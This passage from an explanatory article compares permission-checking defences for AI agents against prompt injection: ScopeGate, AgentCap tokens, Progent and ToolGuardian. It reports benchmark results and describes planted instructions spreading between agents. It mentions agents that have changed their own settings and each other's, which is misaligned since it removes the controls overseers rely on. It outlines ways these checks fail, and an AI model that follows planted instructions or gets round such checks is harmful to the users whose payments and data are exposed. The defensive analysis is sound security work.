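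In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 acted as the attacker and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. In 40 rounds it made 29 unauthorised requests, all of which failed, along with nine malformed requests and two harmless ones. Even if those 29 attempts had been independent, the result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to almost 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

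That calculation also doesn't account for how such code fails. ScopeGate gives the same answer to the same request every time, so its safety depends on whether some untested request exposes a bug, as NaN did. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the counts cover only the cases and the attacker used. There is even less evidence on false alarms. ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless requests in the main control test, but that is weak evidence of how often it would block a real shop's work.

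### What an AgentCap token contains

AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, introduced in November, also checks each call. If it approves a call, it issues a signed capability token, and a separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the MCP server. A token for paying one of the walking club's bills might contain the following:

| Part of the token | Example |
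|---|---|
| Agent and session | The secretary's assistant, in the current session |
| Action and resource | Make a change, in the club's bank transfers |
| Declared purpose | Pay a bill |
| Expiry and number of calls | 30 seconds, one call |
| Prerequisites | The assistant must already have permission to check the balance |
| Forbidden combinations | Groups of permissions the assistant must not hold at the same time |
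| Records | The token's ID, its time of issue, the agent's trust score and a link to the audit log |

These limits make the token much less useful to a thief than the OAuth tokens in the Drift breach. The gateway checks which agent is presenting the token, and the token stops working after one call or 30 seconds.

Like one of Hardy's capabilities, AgentCap's token both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. But Tymshare's customer would have handed over a capability for a file they had chosen. AgentCap creates a token only after the model has asked for a call. If planted text has already misled the model, the request for the token is misleading too, so the protection has to come from the conditions for issuing it.

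One of those conditions concerns where a value came from. The policy's author specifies which values are protected, such as the recipient of a payment, and which sources are trusted, such as the user's request. AgentCap blocks a tool call if a protected value in it appears only in untrusted sources. Suppose the owner of the village hall emails the club an invoice. The payment can go ahead if the account number is also in the club's list of suppliers and the policy lists that source as trusted. If the number appears only in the email, AgentCap blocks the payment, even if the invoice is genuine.

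CaMeL follows each value through a program. AgentCap instead records what each source supplied and checks whether a trusted source supports the value, so it can work with an ordinary agent that chooses its tool calls one at a time.

### A score that falls quickly and recovers slowly

AgentCap also starts each agent with a trust score of 0.8. Every anomaly, meaning a refused request or a call that the surrounding system flags, reduces the score by 30 per cent. Three anomalies in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. After the second, the agent loses its permissions to make changes, and after the third it loses all its remaining permissions.

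Recovery is much slower. A normal outcome raises a score of t to t + 0.01(1 − t). The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so with the default settings a single anomaly would block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal operations.

This makes sense if refusals usually indicate an attack. But AgentCap also refuses some legitimate requests, for example when the model skips a prerequisite or uses a genuine account number that appears only in an email. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, and none blocked a legitimate request in their trials. Each trial included only one such request, however, so the result doesn't show what would happen to an agent that made several innocent mistakes over a long day of use.

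### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces and on InjecAgent, an older benchmark. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 planted instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each request involves content an outsider could change, such as a product review or a shared note. Thirty of the instructions are meant to cause direct harm, such as by transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 are meant to steal data. A theft counts only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it to the attacker.

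InjecAgent is simpler than AgentDojo because each case begins just after the agent has read the planted text. It is also a less direct test of whether an agent finishes its work, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to add 51 cases without attacks to measure that.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success rate without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
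|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

With no attack, AgentCap lowered the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4, and on InjecAgent by 11.7 and 5.9 points. CaMeL's policies caused a much larger drop in the banking tests. Each AgentCap check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, so the drawback is refused work rather than delay.

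The policies were the same for both models, so GPT-5.4 scored zero despite the gaps that let some attacks succeed on GPT-4o. Those attacks fell into three groups. Some changed only the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls does not cover. Others changed a value that the policy did not protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Attackers who adapted to the policy might have found a gap that worked on GPT-5.4 too.

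GPT-5.4 also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have made it easier to attack in the first place. Each result comes from a single run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies before running any tests, but they had already read the descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks, whereas someone writing a policy for the walking club would have to guess what the secretary might ask for.

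### Progent, where a model writes the policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to avoid that guesswork. A language model writes a new policy for each request, listing the permitted tools and values, and ordinary code blocks every call that matches none of the policy's rules.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name.

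Progent treats these two changes differently. A change takes effect automatically if the new policy allows no calls that the old one blocked. Otherwise, a person or an automated system must approve it. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies, so planted text cannot get a wider policy accepted as a narrower one. Only 6 per cent of the changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

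Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with GPT-4o. That test automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. This effectively disabled the guarantee, so the low rate depended on the model writing sensible policies. The rate was 2.5 per cent when the first policy was frozen, and zero when a person reviewed the policy and every expansion.

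*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in a tool's result may cause Progent to relax its own restrictions. Requiring approval addresses this risk, but automatic approval does not, and approval from a tired user who just clicks "Allow" offers little more protection.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that AgentCap had a lower attack success rate than Progent and completed more tasks. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.35 per cent of tasks without an attack and 74.88 per cent under attack, compared with 68.04 and 59.64 per cent for Progent. Progent's policies often permitted only the values the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

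The comparison doesn't establish that AgentCap's tokens are the better mechanism, because researchers wrote AgentCap's policies by hand while GPT-4o wrote Progent's on the spot. Progent's own reported attack success rate of 1.0 per cent is also lower than AgentCap's 5.09 per cent, although the rerun included more attacks, two of which Progent's released code disables. Hand-written policies also helped Progent on another benchmark, ASB, where they let no attacks through and model-written ones let through 3.9 per cent.

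### A correct policy outside the model's reach

ScopeGate and AgentCap rely on a correct policy that the model cannot influence. Mellafe Zuvic interprets the second condition strictly, so that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if a developer prepares it long in advance. Otherwise an attacker who influenced the model could add an account to the permitted list and then request a payment to it. Progent breaks this rule by design, and so would a developer who asked a coding agent to draft ScopeGate's lists.

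An agent may still be able to change a policy that is left out of its prompt. On a developer's computer, agents have changed their own settings and each other's, and they could change a policy in an ordinary file just as easily. The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. Shi and colleagues point out that Progent, when run as a separate proxy, cannot control tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never pass through the proxy.

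A policy may be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. AgentCap includes a program that checks policies before use, and it found a mistake in the researchers' own customer-service example. No agent could get permission to delete a customer, because the prerequisites conflicted with the forbidden combinations. A similar pattern had appeared in the banking policy. These policies were small, with 28 pairs of permissions to compare for customer service and 55 for banking, whereas a policy with 100 permissions would have 4,950 pairs. A computer can check the pairs quickly, but a person still has to decide which combinations are dangerous.

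For some tasks, people can write a correct policy before the agent starts. A shop owner knows the shop's bank account and can update the policy if the shop changes banks. For an open-ended request such as "deal with the club's mail", a fixed policy will be too strict for some messages or too loose for others. Progent can adjust its policy as it goes, but the difficult decision then becomes a request for approval.

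The assumption is therefore reasonable for payments, refunds and patient records, where the important values are known and rarely change, but it is much weaker for a general assistant.

### Permitted values and the wrong purpose

A tool call can satisfy every rule about its argument values and still do something the user never wanted. Suppose the secretary asks the assistant to email Sunday's plan to the members. One policy allows any recipient on the membership list. Another, like AgentCap's, requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, and the membership list counts as one.

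| What the assistant tries to do | Recipient on the permitted list | Recipient from a trusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Email the café, as a web comment asks | Refused | Refused |
| Email a new member whose address is only in a message | Refused, though the secretary wants it | Refused, though the secretary wants it |
| Send one member everyone's phone numbers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send all members the wrong meeting time | Allowed | Allowed |

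More rules could catch some of this. The policy might forbid attaching the membership list to any email, but the secretary will sometimes need to send it to the treasurer. Requiring the meeting time to come from a trusted source would not help if the assistant took the opening hours from the museum's page, as the secretary asked.

AgentCap's declared purpose doesn't solve the problem, because the model declares it. A misled model can request permission to send the plan and then attach something else. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao state that the declaration doesn't prove good behaviour. It only ties a token to one of the purposes the policy allows for that tool. Kale's signed record of the user's request is stronger here, though it leaves out the values.

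Progent has the same limit. Shi and colleagues exclude from its scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several acceptable ones. Permission checks can't prevent this because the agent is allowed to choose any of those products.

Some wrong purposes can be detected only by looking at several calls together. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of network access, which is fine for checking the weather but may be unsafe after the agent has read private files. The system records the agent's past actions and applies rules to combinations of them. It classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, and its performance fell substantially without the rules about combinations and about whether tools behaved as described. AgentCap similarly forbids certain combinations. Neither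 system would catch the wrong meeting time, because it requires no dangerous combination.

### Instructions passed from one agent to another

Tool calls are harder to check when agents delegate work to each other. On 7 October 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that a researcher had shown how a planted instruction could enter one agent and then reach others as an ordinary request from a trusted agent. The researcher's June draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), calls this "protocol pivoting" because the attack moves between MCP and the protocols that agents use to communicate, such as Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A).

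In the draft's example, an agent reads the planted instruction and uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service. It then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. The second agent negotiates with an outside company under the first agent's identity. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint, also describes the reverse, in which a malicious agent impersonates another and gets access to MCP tools.

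This is a plausible pattern, not a record of a breach. The draft was a working document that expired on 3 December, and Syed had tested the accompanying scanner only on specially built examples. Syed is also wrong that MCP has no binding security requirements, since MCP's rules on tokens are binding. SecurityLab links the research to a real flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox, which could follow a redirect to an internal address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, and a malicious prompt could trigger it. That supports the step in which an agent reaches an internal service, but the record includes nothing about instructions passing between agents.

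AgentCap's rule for delegation would change the step where the second agent inherits the first one's trust. An agent can pass on a permission only if the new token covers the same action a and resource r, allows no more calls b, lasts no longer than the original's expiry e, and permits fewer further delegations d:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

If the secretary's assistant had permission to make one bank transfer in the next 30 seconds, it could give another agent that permission or one that expires sooner, but not access to the mailbox. The gateway checks the whole chain of delegated permissions back to the original token. In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated permissions or use them in an unrelated session.

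The rule narrows a permission but not the resource it covers. An assistant with a permission for the club's whole folder therefore cannot pass on access to just one file unless the policy defines a separate permission for that file.

The rule also doesn't limit the permissions that the second agent already has. Suppose the club treasurer's agent is allowed to make payments and the secretary's assistant is not. A planted comment could lead the assistant to ask the treasurer's agent for a payment. The assistant would delegate no permissions, and the treasurer's agent would use its own, which makes it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. Gallo's stricter rule would block the payment if the secretary's original request did not cover payments.

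AgentCap could still block the payment if its policy treated messages from other agents as untrusted and the recipient's account appeared only in those messages. SecurityLab also advises developers to distrust such messages and authorise sensitive actions separately. This is harder when the two agents belong to different organisations, as in the last step of Syed's example, because they may not share a policy or a gateway. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between separately run agents to future work.
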